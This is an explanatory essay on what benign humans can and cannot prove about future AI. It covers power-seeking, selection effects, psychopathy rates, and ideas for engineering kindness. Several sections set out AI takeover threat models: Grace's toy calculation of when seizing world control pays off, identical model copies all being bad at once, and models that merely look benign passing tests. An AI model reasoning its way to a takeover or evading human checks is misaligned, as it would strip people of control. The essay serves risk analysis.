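# What existence proofs of benign intelligent agents can and cannot show about AI

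## What one example of a benign mind can prove

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence often appeal to minds that already exist. In the everyday version, people are intelligent and most of them do not try to rule the world, so there is no reason to expect that an intelligent machine would. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes a version by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors" and cites women as an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without this defect. In a scholarly version, *Position Paper: Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that researchers should base their expectations of artificial general intelligence (AI with something like the breadth of human abilities) much more on the only general intelligence that exists so far, which is that of animals and especially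 humans.

People on the other side worry about loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They usually reply that a well-behaved human is only an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to at least one instance of it. Birds showed throughout human history that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but for nearly all of that time nobody could build an aeroplane.

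### Terms

Here, an agent is benign if it pursues goals without trying to destroy others or seize control from them. This standard is low, so a benign agent can still be selfish, rude or wrong about most things.

An agent can count as benign for two different reasons. It may be restrained by disposition, meaning it does not want to dominate others even when it could, or by circumstance, meaning it cannot dominate them or doing so would not be worthwhile. Carlsmith illustrates how much circumstances matter by noting that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Someone who has never been offered the cheque may look uninterested in money. An observer cannot easily tell the two kinds of restraint apart until the circumstances change.

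Alignment is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what its developers or users intend. It overlaps with being benign, but the two can come apart. Carlsmith describes an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. That system is misaligned, and people may suffer for it, yet it makes no attempt to gain power or to stop anyone switching it off, so it is benign in the sense used here. In the other direction, a system that faithfully helps its user to overthrow a government is aligned with that user and is not benign. (Plain incompetence is different again. If an AI tries to make its owner money and loses it by misjudging a share price, nothing is wrong with its objectives.)

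A mind's producing process is whatever made it. For a person, that is evolution and upbringing; for a dog, breeding; for a company, incorporation under law; and for an AI model, training. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them, called "weights", determine how the model responds to any input. Training gradually adjusts those weights, and two training methods matter most for this debate.

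Imitative learning trains a model to predict what a person would write or do next in a given situation. The model then outputs that prediction.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a high score. The designers choose only how to score behaviour, so the model may find ways to earn a high score that they never thought of.

Developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use both, starting with imitation of an enormous body of text.

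### Three claims of rising strength

"People are benign, so AI can be too" may mean any of these:

1. A benign intelligent agent is possible.
2. Some known process makes benign intelligent agents.
3. The process that developers will actually use to build advanced AI will probably make a benign one.

A single benign intelligent agent shows that such agents are possible. It also refutes the claim that all intelligent agents seek domination. An intelligent librarian with no drive to conquer, for example, is enough to show that intelligence does not always bring that drive.

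The librarian is also some evidence that a known process makes benign agents, because evolution and upbringing made this one. How strong that evidence is depends on what counts as "known". Parents can repeat the upbringing, but nobody can rerun the evolution or fully explain which parts of either made the librarian benign. If a kind character depends on having a human body, for example, or on relying on other people for food for fifteen years, engineers have no obvious way to reproduce the process in an AI, even though the librarian shows that it can work. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes attributes much of people's kindness to social instincts that evolved. But in *Why We Should Expect Ruthless Sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) also says that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into the kind of AI that worries him, which learns by reinforcement and plans ahead. ("ASI" is artificial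 superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.)

The example of the librarian doesn't settle whether future training will probably make a benign AI, which is where most of the real disagreement lies. Carlsmith's argument, for instance, leaves a lot of room for benign agents. Its central hypothesis, instrumental convergence, is that because power is useful for almost any goal, an AI that understands the world well, plans ahead, and pursues objectives its designers did not intend should be expected "in general and by default" to seek power in ways they did not intend either. Carlsmith says explicitly that this is an empirical claim and not a truth about the concept of an agent, so there could be exceptions. He describes one, a version of the grid system that plans strategically to favour one town but never considers plans that involve seizing power. He writes that it would be great news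 if such systems turned out to be easy to train.

So pointing to one benign planner does not refute Carlsmith, just as one wooden house that has stood for three centuries does not show that an insurer is wrong to charge more for wooden houses. Evidence against his argument would have to be about rates, such as a finding that ordinary training reliably produces harmless planners. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. These estimates imply that he already thinks such a catastrophe can be avoided and probably will be, so the dispute is about how much risk remains.

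### A possibility proof that supplies no method

Some people think an aligned superintelligence might be impossible even in principle. Roko, a pseudonymous writer on the internet forum LessWrong, had often encountered this view and tried to disprove it in *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence* (2024). A nonconstructive proof shows that something exists without producing it. For example, we can be sure that any group of thirteen people includes at least two who were born in the same month, even if we don't know which two.

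Roko argues, roughly, that some possible computation has outputs that would lead to the best outcome people could have reached. If people follow lists of instructions of limited length, they can bring about only finitely many states of the world, because there are only finitely many such lists. At least one of those states is as good as any other, and some course of action leads to it. A lookup table, which pairs each possible input with an output, could have exactly the actions in that course as its outputs. Any finite lookup table is equivalent to some finite circuit of logic gates, so a computation with those outputs is possible.

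Nobody could write this table down without already knowing which actions lead to the best outcome, and that knowledge is most of what people wanted from the superintelligence. One forum reader sketched a ten-step way to construct it, but the first step was to build a superintelligence that can model humans and the world extremely accurately.

Other readers doubted that the proof establishes even its modest conclusion. Roko counts any computation that achieves the best possible outcome as a superintelligence. A commenter objected that people who think aligned superintelligence is impossible mean a system more intelligent than any human, and that showing that some computation is beneficial does not show that such a system could be. This objection seems right. It leaves Roko with the narrower result, which he states later in the discussion, that AIs can reach any state of the world that humans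 can reach. A much shorter argument from the same discussion may support the conclusion better. A system more capable than people should also be more capable of refraining from action, so it could at least avoid doing harm.

Another commenter complained of a "vast chasm" between what is possible in principle and what anyone can do in practice, since a real superintelligence could devise plans too complicated for people to check. Roko answered that this doesn't affect the argument, which concerns only what AIs can reach. Both are correct. The proof, if it works, removes one reason for despair, but it does not change the odds that any actual training run ends well.

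### How the example came to light

Existing people are better evidence than Roko's table because a real process made them and one can ask how often that process succeeds. But whether an example is evidence about that rate depends heavily on how someone found the example.

An observer wants to find out which of two imaginary processes is running. Process P makes a benign mind 9 times in 10, and process Q makes one once in a million.

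Suppose first that the process has made a billion minds, and the observer learns only that at least one of them is benign. About 900 million would be benign under P and about 1,000 under Q, and the chance of there being none under Q is roughly 1 in 10^434. At least one benign mind is practically certain in both cases, so learning that one exists does not help the observer tell P from Q.

Now suppose the observer draws one mind at random from the billion and finds that it is benign. The chance of that was 0.9 under P and 0.000001 under Q, a ratio of 900,000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the observer should multiply the odds on P by 900,000. Someone who began with even odds should now favour P by 900,000 to 1. Someone who began by thinking Q a thousand times more likely should still now favour P, by 900 to 1.

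In both stories the observer ends up knowing of a benign mind, and it could even be the same mind. The difference lies entirely in how it was found. There are cases in between as well, where somebody examines minds one after another and stops at the first benign one:

| What the observer learns | Chance under P | Chance under Q | Odds the evidence gives P against Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of a billion minds is benign | almost 1 | almost 1 | 1 to 1 |
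| One mind, drawn at random, is benign | 0.9 | 0.000001 | 900,000 to 1 |
| A search finds its first benign mind on the third draw | 0.009 | 0.000001 | 9,000 to 1 |
| A search finds its first benign mind on the seventh draw | 0.0000009 | 0.000001 | 0.9 to 1 |

By the seventh draw the six failures have used up everything that the success was worth. So a searcher who displays the benign mind and keeps quiet about the failures has left out the part that matters. The same goes for an AI developer who trains many versions of a model and shows the public the one that behaves best. (If the developer always selects models in this way, one can fairly count the selection as part of the producing process. The question is then whether the developer's tests can tell a benign model from one that merely looks benign.)

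By this standard, the everyday argument is stronger than the phrase "existence proof" suggests. The people we meet over a lifetime are something like a large random sample, not one selected for lack of interest in world domination, and very few of them try to seize control of everybody else. That is good evidence that evolution and upbringing are more like P than like Q, at least in the circumstances most people live in. One complication is that some outcomes would have left nobody to observe them, an observer selection effect that matters most for minds made by evolution.

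One example of a benign mind is not, by itself, evidence about AI. In Byrnes's essay, a fictional optimist points out that about 100% of the minds anyone has seen, human minds and language models alike, are not ruthless sociopaths, and says there is no reason to expect "some random mind" to be one. Byrnes replies by asking how one is supposed to pick a random mind, since minds "don't just appear out of nowhere". Each comes from some process, and the processes differ enormously. The field of AI alone covers everything from route-finding algorithms to chatbots. A mind drawn at random from one process is evidence about that process. Applying the result to a new process requires a reason to think the two are alike in the ways that matter. This is the problem of choosing a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one.

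### Some and all

Making most AI systems benign may not be enough. Carlsmith's argument requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause at least a trillion dollars of damage, and that some of this power-seeking grows until humanity permanently loses control. The argument could therefore hold even if nearly every AI system were benign. If one bad system could do irreparable harm before anyone stopped it, safety requires every powerful system to be benign, and even a genuine example of a benign mind shows only that some are.

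Suppose there are 100 such systems, each independently benign with probability 0.99. The chance that all 100 are benign is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. With 1,000 systems, it falls to about 1 in 23,000. To have a 99% chance that all 100 are benign, each would have to be benign with probability of about 0.9999.

Whether it is enough for nearly all AI systems to be benign depends on what a single bad one can do. Human societies contain plenty of people who would seize power if they could, and mostly survive them because everyone else is about as capable and far outnumbers them. If benign AI systems could similarly hold a rogue one in check, it might be enough for nearly all to be benign.

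The calculation also assumes independence, and copies of one model are not independent. As Carlsmith notes, an AI system is much easier to duplicate than a brain. If a developer runs 100 copies of a model, they all have the same weights and therefore the same dispositions from training. If the model has a 0.99 chance of being benign, then to a first approximation there is a 99% chance that all the copies are benign and a 1% chance that none of them is. The expected number of bad systems is one, the same as for 100 independent systems with the same odds. But if any of the independent systems were bad, there would probably be only one or two, and the 98 or so benign ones might help to contain them. If the copies were bad, all 100 would be bad at once, with no benign system of comparable ability to help contain them.

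The approximation is imperfect because copies meet different situations. Carlsmith distinguishes a system that would behave as intended on any physically possible input from one that does so only on the inputs it will actually receive. A model might behave well in all but one situation in a million. A single lightly used copy may never meet that situation, while a million busy copies very likely will. Running more copies therefore adds risk, because the same weights get more chances to meet an input on which they fail. It adds much less to the evidence about training. A million well-behaved people are something like a million samples of the process that makes people, but a million well-behaved copies of one model are all the same sample of the training process, observed in a million situations.

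## Ordinary people as examples of benign intelligence

The best-known arguments from ordinary people to harmless AI separate intelligence from the wish for power. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and holds that the goal itself must come from elsewhere: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence in general. He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection working on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that few prophets of takeover imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems but with "no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization". In a 2018 Popular Science article, *We're told to fear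 robots*, Pinker added the example of the shmoos, cartoon creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He thinks a designed mind could just as easily turn out like that.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case using more animal examples. They wrote that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do", although it can serve one. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, presumably no more intelligent, fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. They argue that AI systems never needed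 a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

All of this counts against a law that every intelligent agent seeks conquest, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on such a law. It requires only that an agent have goals that power would help it achieve. Even an agent as selfless as a shmoo might want control of resources that would help it serve others.

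If men's aggression comes from natural selection, then the reluctance to hurt people that most men and women feel presumably does too, and an AI that never evolved might lack both. The remaining reason to expect AI to be benign is the assurance that it will pursue the goals people set for it. But whether developers can reliably set those goals is in dispute, and the example of elephants doesn't help settle it.

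The example of women has a weakness of its own, which is that for most of history few women were in a position to conquer anything. Their record mixes restraint by disposition with restraint by circumstance, as most people's does. (Pinker had another reason for calm, that progress in AI would be slow enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way. That is an argument about timetables, and it has aged less well.)

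### How often the process fails

People are still good evidence about the process that made them, because there are billions of them and we can count the failures. One obvious failure is psychopathy, a personality marked by shallow emotion, lack of remorse and disregard for social and moral norms, often hidden behind superficial charm and an appearance of normality.

Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled the published studies. They searched three databases in June 2021, screened 147 publications, and dropped those that covered only prisoners, patients or children, or that gave no rate of psychopathy. That left 15 studies, with 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults from seven countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Sweden, Belgium and Portugal.

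| Samples | Pooled rate of psychopathy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| Assessed with the standard clinical checklist | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Assessed in other ways | 5.4% | 1.9% to 9.5% |
| Men | 7.9% | 1.6% to 15.8% |
| Women | 2.9% | 0.5% to 5.9% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0% to 5% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7% to 10.6% |
| Staff of particular organisations | 12.9% | 3.2% to 24.7% |

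Prevalence in single samples ranged from 0 to 21%, and much of the spread seems to come from how researchers measured psychopathy and in whom. With the standard instrument, Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a clinician scores 20 items from an interview and the person's records, and usually counts a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. Nearly all the studies that used something else relied on self-report questionnaires. The high figure for organisations comes from three samples with 668 people between them. Seven of the 16 samples were made up of students, a large share for an estimate about adults in general. Sanz-García and colleagues also read the wider research as showing that psychopathy is a matter of degree, which would make any cut-off partly a convention. In *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025) wrote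 that nobody had yet studied the outcomes associated with psychopathy in a representative sample of the US population.

The figures for the two sexes give Pinker some support, although the intervals overlap and 2.9% is not zero.

These numbers measure how often evolution and upbringing produce an adult without the usual concern for other people, and somewhere between 1% and 5% seems a reasonable estimate. They don't measure the share of people who would seize power if they could. Most people with psychopathy never try to take power beyond a workplace, and some conquerors would probably have scored low on tests for psychopathy.

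Human societies tolerate that rate, but it would be alarming in a method for making very powerful machines. Among 100 independent minds, the chance that none would fail is about 30% if the failure rate is 1.2%, and about 1% if it is 4.5%.

Psychopathy is an existence proof in the other direction, since it shows that a mind can understand people well enough to charm them without caring what happens to them. Byrnes is interested in a related group of personality disorders because they may help explain where caring comes from. Something in the brain tends to make people nice to their friends and family, and it evidently doesn't work normally in people with these disorders. If researchers knew what it was, they might be able to put something like it into an AI.

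### Opening the box

In July 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed a use for the human example that does not depend on how many people are good. They argued that everything a person values came to be valued during that person's lifetime. Some combination of brain and experience led one person to care about dogs and another to care about honesty. Even if nobody knows how this happened, the existence of these people shows that it did, so researchers have something definite to look for. Turner, who wrote up the argument, credits Pope with the habit behind it, which is to ask how people come to have a desirable property before speculating about how to give it to an AI.

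Their main example is an old puzzle in AI safety, which is to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define (carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms), so the puzzle can focus on the harder problem of making a program pursue a goal in the real world. The program has to care about actual diamonds rather than readings on its own sensors, which it could fake. Its goal also has to survive if it discovers that its physics was wrong and that atoms are not what it took them for. The solutions that Turner had read started from idealised mathematical agents with vast computing power. He compared this to losing your phone and having a friend suggest that you check an exact latitude and longitude on another continent. The phone could be there, but you would have no reason to look there first. Some people do care about diamonds,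 and one could begin by finding out how that happened.

The argument needs only some real thing that people care about for itself, such as their children or their dogs, so it doesn't depend on the example of diamonds. One reader objected that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry, and that people want a status symbol that a cartel taught them to want, which seems a fair complaint about diamonds.

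Turner also compares people to "protein computers" built by an alien species. In this thought experiment, an alien says its species dealt with the alignment problem a while ago by training these computers with something like reinforcement learning. The rewards may have been quite crude, such as a signal that fires when sensors detect a certain carbohydrate, yet some of the computers ended up with human values. The alien has forgotten how the method worked and can't promise that it would hold for more intelligent systems, but it leaves behind a few billion of the computers. Turner thinks that many alignment researchers should then drop what they are doing and study them.

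Turner and Pope want to learn which features of brain and experience matter for which values, well enough to build an AI that cared about whatever they chose, such as diamonds, pressing green buttons or human welfare. If people turned out to have some peculiarity of the brain without which they would grow up with quite different values, that would be worth knowing too. Turner and Pope explicitly decline to argue that because alignment has worked for dogs and people, it will probably work for an AI somewhat smarter than people. That argument would treat the human mind as a black box and extrapolate from its good results to a different kind of mind.

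This avoids the objection that people and AI come from different processes, because Turner and Pope do not assume that the processes are alike. Because they don't make that assumption, however, they can't offer Pinker's reassurance. They advise on where to look without estimating the odds of success.

To meet their demanding standard, an explanation of why people are kind would have to name the reward circuits that reinforced particular habits in childhood, the experiences that triggered those circuits, and what the child already had to understand at the time. "People are kind because evolution selected for kindness" falls short because it doesn't tell an engineer how a brain produces kindness. Turner could fill in only parts of such an explanation, and a sceptic in the discussion that followed had never seen one that complete for anything in human psychology. Another sceptic compared the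 proposal to announcing that atomic nuclei hold a great deal of untapped energy, which is true, but the energy is untapped because nobody has found a good way to tap it. A defender answered that physicists have worked hard on nuclei, while hardly anyone had studied people with alignment in mind. That was a fair answer in 2022, though it rested on hopes for research that nobody had done.

### Ten bits

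A participant in the same discussion argued that the enormous variation in how much people care about others, including those weaker than themselves, is a reason for optimism. Only about 10 bits of selection separate a typical person from the most aligned person in 1,000.

Each bit of selection halves a group, so choosing the best half takes one bit, the best quarter takes two, and the best one in 1,000 takes about ten (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). The argument is that if so little selection takes you from the median person to someone remarkably good, then whatever produces goodness in people must be able to produce much more of it, and engineers who understood it could strengthen it.

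The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that someone can identify the most aligned person. Suppose that alignment follows a bell curve and that a test measures it imperfectly. The top scorer out of 1,000 will on average score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but their true alignment will on average exceed the mean by only that amount times the correlation between test scores and true alignment. With a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.6 standard deviations, the level of the best person in 19, so the selection is worth a little over four bits instead of ten. With a correlation of 0.3, the top scorer is on average about as aligned as the best person in six.

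The problem gets worse if some candidates can fake the test. Suppose that 12 people in a group of 1,000 are psychopaths, in line with the 1.2% estimate, and that half of them can fake a perfect score. Suppose also that 1% of the others, about ten people, earn a perfect score honestly. Someone who picks at random among the perfect scorers then has a 38% chance of picking a psychopath, compared with 1.2% if they pick at random from the whole group.

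Even a perfect test would only identify a good person, without showing how to make one. Choosing one of 1,000 existing people takes ten bits of information, far less than it took to produce them. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can carry up to two bits. Much of that has nothing to do with kindness, and nobody knows how much does, but it gives some idea of how much the ten bits leave out.

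Variation among people is also shaky evidence of room for improvement. Men vary a good deal in height, but it doesn't follow that one could grow to four metres and still walk. More modestly, variation lets researchers compare people who care about animals, say, with those who don't, and look for what made the difference. That would help explain how people come to have their values, whether or not goodness is easy to produce.

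### A lever without its machinery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) that raising an AI in a kind family would not make it kind, even if upbringing helps to make people kind. The title comes from a television plot he was told about, in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain pries off the lever that switches this power on and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too.

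Yudkowsky thinks upbringing gets the credit for how children turn out because parents can see it and vary it, while the machinery it works on, the evolved brain of a human child, is hidden and much the same in every family. He gives the example of an animal that grows a thick coat in cold weather. It needs everything that an always-furry animal needs, plus a way of sensing cold and a connection between the two. Its response to the environment therefore takes more inherited machinery, even though the cold appears to make the coat. Language is a more striking example. Children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages with no proper grammar end up speaking a language that has one, which they can't have copied from the adults. By the same reasoning, an AI that simply maximises the number of paperclips would still do so after being raised in the most loving home.

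Real cases support the same conclusion. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes mentions people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth in a human family, with ample affection and gentle firmness. He notes that such stories "often end with somebody’s limbs getting ripped off".

Parts of Yudkowsky's essay are out of date. He asked whether programmers would write the code for a sullen teenager line by line, but nobody writes today's language models that way. They learn a lot of human behaviour from text without anyone deciding to put it there. One reader also doubted that the lesson of the fur coat applies to general learners. A mind that can multiply every pair of numbers except 6 and 13 is probably more complicated than one that can multiply them all, so an open-ended ability to learn from one's surroundings might be simpler than a set of fixed responses.

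The central point holds despite both objections, because an environment's effect on a learner depends on the learner, whoever or whatever built it. In a later conversation with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, Yudkowsky applied this point to current AI. He expected many things to go differently than they do in children, and added that even if one or three of them went exactly the same way, "this will not be enough to save us".

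Yudkowsky accepts that people are an existence proof of benign intelligence. He is reasonably confident that machinery made of silicon can do whatever machinery made of carbon can. The captain could have gone aboard the alien ship, analysed how it worked and someday understood it, which is more or less what Turner and Pope recommend.

Yudkowsky and Turner disagree about how complex a mechanism it takes to make people benign. Yudkowsky describes the human response to upbringing as sloppy and noisy, the product of millions of years of trial and error under particular conditions. Turner finds the evidence for that kind of complexity surprisingly weak, and suspects that fairly crude rewards and a powerful learning process account for most of how people turn out. If Turner is right, engineers might be able to reproduce the essentials, but if Yudkowsky is right, they could copy much of the mechanism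 and still miss a part that mattered.

### Why people wince

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that empathy began as a side effect of predicting other people. Our ancestors did better if they could predict their rivals and allies. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own brain as a model because it was much like everyone else's. So, they suggest, evolution produced a way of running one's own brain as if one were somebody else. The pretence affects one's own feelings too. When you see a man drop a rock on his toe, part of your brain represents what that would be like, and you wince.

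Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI has no such shortcut, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, does not start with a humanlike brain that it could reuse as a model of humans. The AI has to learn from scratch what a stubbed toe means to a person, and it can learn this as a fact about something foreign to it. They compare kindness to the blood in a human arm. The arm needs blood, but a robot arm can lift things without it, and an AI may likewise do everything that kindness did for our ancestors by some other means.

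Yudkowsky and Soares think much about human kindness was accidental. Evolved aliens who were better at arithmetic before they formed large groups might have tracked kinship exactly, 50% for one relative and 12.5% for another, and never developed a warmth that could extend to strangers. Some of the accidents were cultural. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people, played a real part in ending most slavery, and they are not sure that humanity would have ended it otherwise. They would be sad but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. In a shorter companion piece, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, they doubt that rerunning evolution on primates would reliably produce kindness again.

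The story about the toe is plausible, though Yudkowsky and Soares say it is oversimplified. It also fits the existence of psychopaths, who can predict other people without feeling for them. But the contrast with AI is less sharp for language models. A system that learns by predicting what people write has to represent human pain and pleasure in some detail, and it may well use some of the same machinery to produce its own replies. That is not yet sympathy, since a model can represent pain without minding it. It would take experiments on such models, rather than an account of ancestral apes, to show whether anything in them connects the two.

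The argument from contingency is a serious objection to the view that all intelligent minds tend to become decent, but a much weaker one to a plan to build kindness in deliberately. If kindness depended on a long series of accidents, nobody should expect it to arise by default from a process without them. But once a human brain exists, how it works no longer depends on the history that produced it, so an engineer who understood the brain could ignore that history.

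### Copying, adapting and the Wright brothers

Defenders of studying people argue that an AI need not face the evolutionary pressures that made people kind in order to be kind itself, just as the Wright brothers did not need to re-evolve birds to build an aeroplane. They add that a copy need not share the limits of the original. Cargo planes rely on the same aerodynamics as birds, but they can lift more than a ton, which no living bird can do.

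This answers the claim that only evolution can make a kind mind. But people had to understand lift and control before they could turn the example of birds into aeroplanes, and nobody yet has an equivalent understanding of kindness. Kindness is also harder to test than flight, because it is obvious when an aeroplane doesn't fly, whereas a mind that only appears kind may pass every test until its circumstances change.

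Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky that a loving family is not enough, and with Turner and Pope that people are worth studying. He proposes, in what he calls a somewhat oversimplified form, that the right innate social instincts plus the right life experience would produce an AI with good motives. Researchers would work out how the human instincts operate, then edit them before installing them in an AI. He means a future AI that learns and plans roughly as the brain does, not today's chatbots. The main alternative he sees is to control directly what such an AI wants, and he points out that there is no existence proof of that in nature.

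Byrnes has evidential as well as engineering reasons for not simply copying people. We could predict an AI's behaviour from human behaviour if the AI resembled humans in every respect, but it won't. It will probably not grow up in a human body in a human community, it might have ten times as many neurons, and researchers might manage to reverse-engineer only the most important fifth of the circuitry. Byrnes doesn't know how greater intelligence would affect such a mind's motives, and he sees no obvious link between the two in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but Noether was by all appearances good and Shockley, in Byrnes's opinion, was not. Human behaviour is therefore not direct evidence of how such an AI would behave. Predicting that would require a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form moral intuitions, which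 Byrnes describes as a whole textbook that nobody has written.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sketches four innate rewards that he thinks account for much of human social life. "Sympathy Reward" makes you feel good when a friend feels good and bad when the friend suffers. "Approval Reward" makes you feel good when people you like or admire think well of you, and over the years grows into pride in being a certain sort of person. The other two reverse these for enemies, making you enjoy seeing them suffer and enjoy provoking them. Byrnes would leave the two that concern enemies out of an AI, along with teenage angst and the craving for status.

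Even sympathy could go badly wrong in an AI. An AI with nothing but sympathy might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would make them feel wonderful. Byrnes hopes that approval, and the pride that grows out of it, would prevent this, because someone who takes pride in respecting other people's wishes wouldn't do that. Sympathy can also be misdirected. In humans it seems to respond to cues such as faces and voices, and people can fail to feel it for others who deserve it or feel it for teddy bears. An AI with misdirected sympathy might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria.

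Byrnes went back and forth over whether the desire for approval works only among rough equals. He is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable AI could find lies that nobody would ever catch, and if it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it. But Byrnes worries about being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, and he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. This suggests that pride in being honest moves him more than fear of anyone's reaction. People can also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could brainwash. He tentatively concludes that motives like these can survive extreme differences in power, but that "it’s not automatic" and happens only when the mind acquires them in the right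 way.

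## People who hold great power

Almost no one has ever been able to dominate everyone else, so the good behavior of ordinary people doesn't show how much of their restraint comes from disposition. Only restraint that comes from disposition would carry over to an agent that could take control if it chose. Studying people who face fewer constraints than usual is one way to learn more.

### The price of taking over

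Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks circumstances may restrain AI too. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is existential risk), Grace (2022) observes that she has plenty of goals, such as good romance, but spends very little time trying to take over the universe to achieve them. Having the universe would probably help if she could get it without effort. But getting it would be so difficult and take so many resources that she calls the idea "entirely laughable" as a step towards almost any human goal.

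Grace agrees with Carlsmith that power is useful for almost anything, but doubts that it is worth what it takes to get it. She accepts that an AI would probably find a takeover easier than she would, since it is better placed both to defeat humanity and to survive the end of civilisation. But she thinks the usual argument for AI risk never shows that the difference is large enough to turn a takeover from a laughable plan into "obviously always the best move".

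As a toy example, suppose an agent cares about a single goal and has a 60% chance of achieving it by ordinary means. Controlling the world would raise that chance to 95%, but a failed attempt to take control would cut it to zero. The attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.60/0.95, or about 63%. A person whose chance is one in a billion will stick to ordinary means, and so will an AI whose chance is 50%. At 70%, the AI will make the attempt, even though its goal hasn't changed. The threshold is lower for agents that are doing badly, falling to about 1.05% if ordinary means offer only a 1% chance.

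How far ahead an agent plans also affects whether seizing power is worthwhile. Grace points out that someone who mostly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game gathering resources to invest in better chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, and an AI with similarly short horizons would have little use for a conquest that took decades.

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence quickly makes great power easier to gain. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because most human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. By the estimates Grace cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year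 more than people of average IQ, which is far too little to give them great power.

For AIs somewhat smarter than people, these comparisons are better evidence about a single system than about a large population. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at drawing on shared knowledge and at coordinating. She also thinks that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could take over. She notes that incentives explain much of people's good behaviour, and that even particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests. She expects incentives to restrain a narrower range of characters as agents become more capable.

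### Presidents at the end of their terms

A president who reaches a constitutional term limit has to give up great power on a known date, and often has some means of keeping it. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked at every country that had presidential term limits at any time after 2000, except some very small or unusual cases. They found 234 occasions up to August 2018, across 106 countries, when a president's final term was due to expire. For each country, they used news reports and earlier research to write a memo on whether the leader tried to stay and what happened.

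They counted 60 attempts, about two-thirds of them successful. By their count, about one-third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and about half tried if the strongest democracies are excluded. (Sixty out of 234 is only 26%. The gap may come from presidents who lost office before their term was due to expire.) In 46 of the 60 cases, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election.

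This rate of grasping at power is far higher than anybody would guess from the people they meet, but the grasping is fairly mild. An extra term falls far short of world domination, some of these presidents were very popular, and in six of the 60 cases the beneficiary was a past or future president rather than the one in office.

The presidents who did not try to stay in office are hard to interpret. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay, but said he never tried because he knew he would fail. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva dismissed his supporters' proposal to change Brazil's constitution to allow him a third term. Versteeg and colleagues count neither as an attempt, which makes sense for their purposes. But Rawlings was held back by his poor chances, and Lula may have declined because of his character or because he judged that he would fail too. The share of presidents who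 left on time is therefore an upper limit on the share who were content to go.

Popular resistance stopped most of the attempts that failed. In Burkina Faso, protesters set fire to the national legislature. Courts did much less, and Colombia's Constitutional Court is the only one that Versteeg and colleagues credit with halting an attempt. In 30% of the successful cases, courts helped the president stay in office. This pattern is worrying when extended to AI, because popular resistance works by withdrawing the cooperation a president needs from soldiers, officials and taxpayers. An AI that could do their work itself would depend on them much less.

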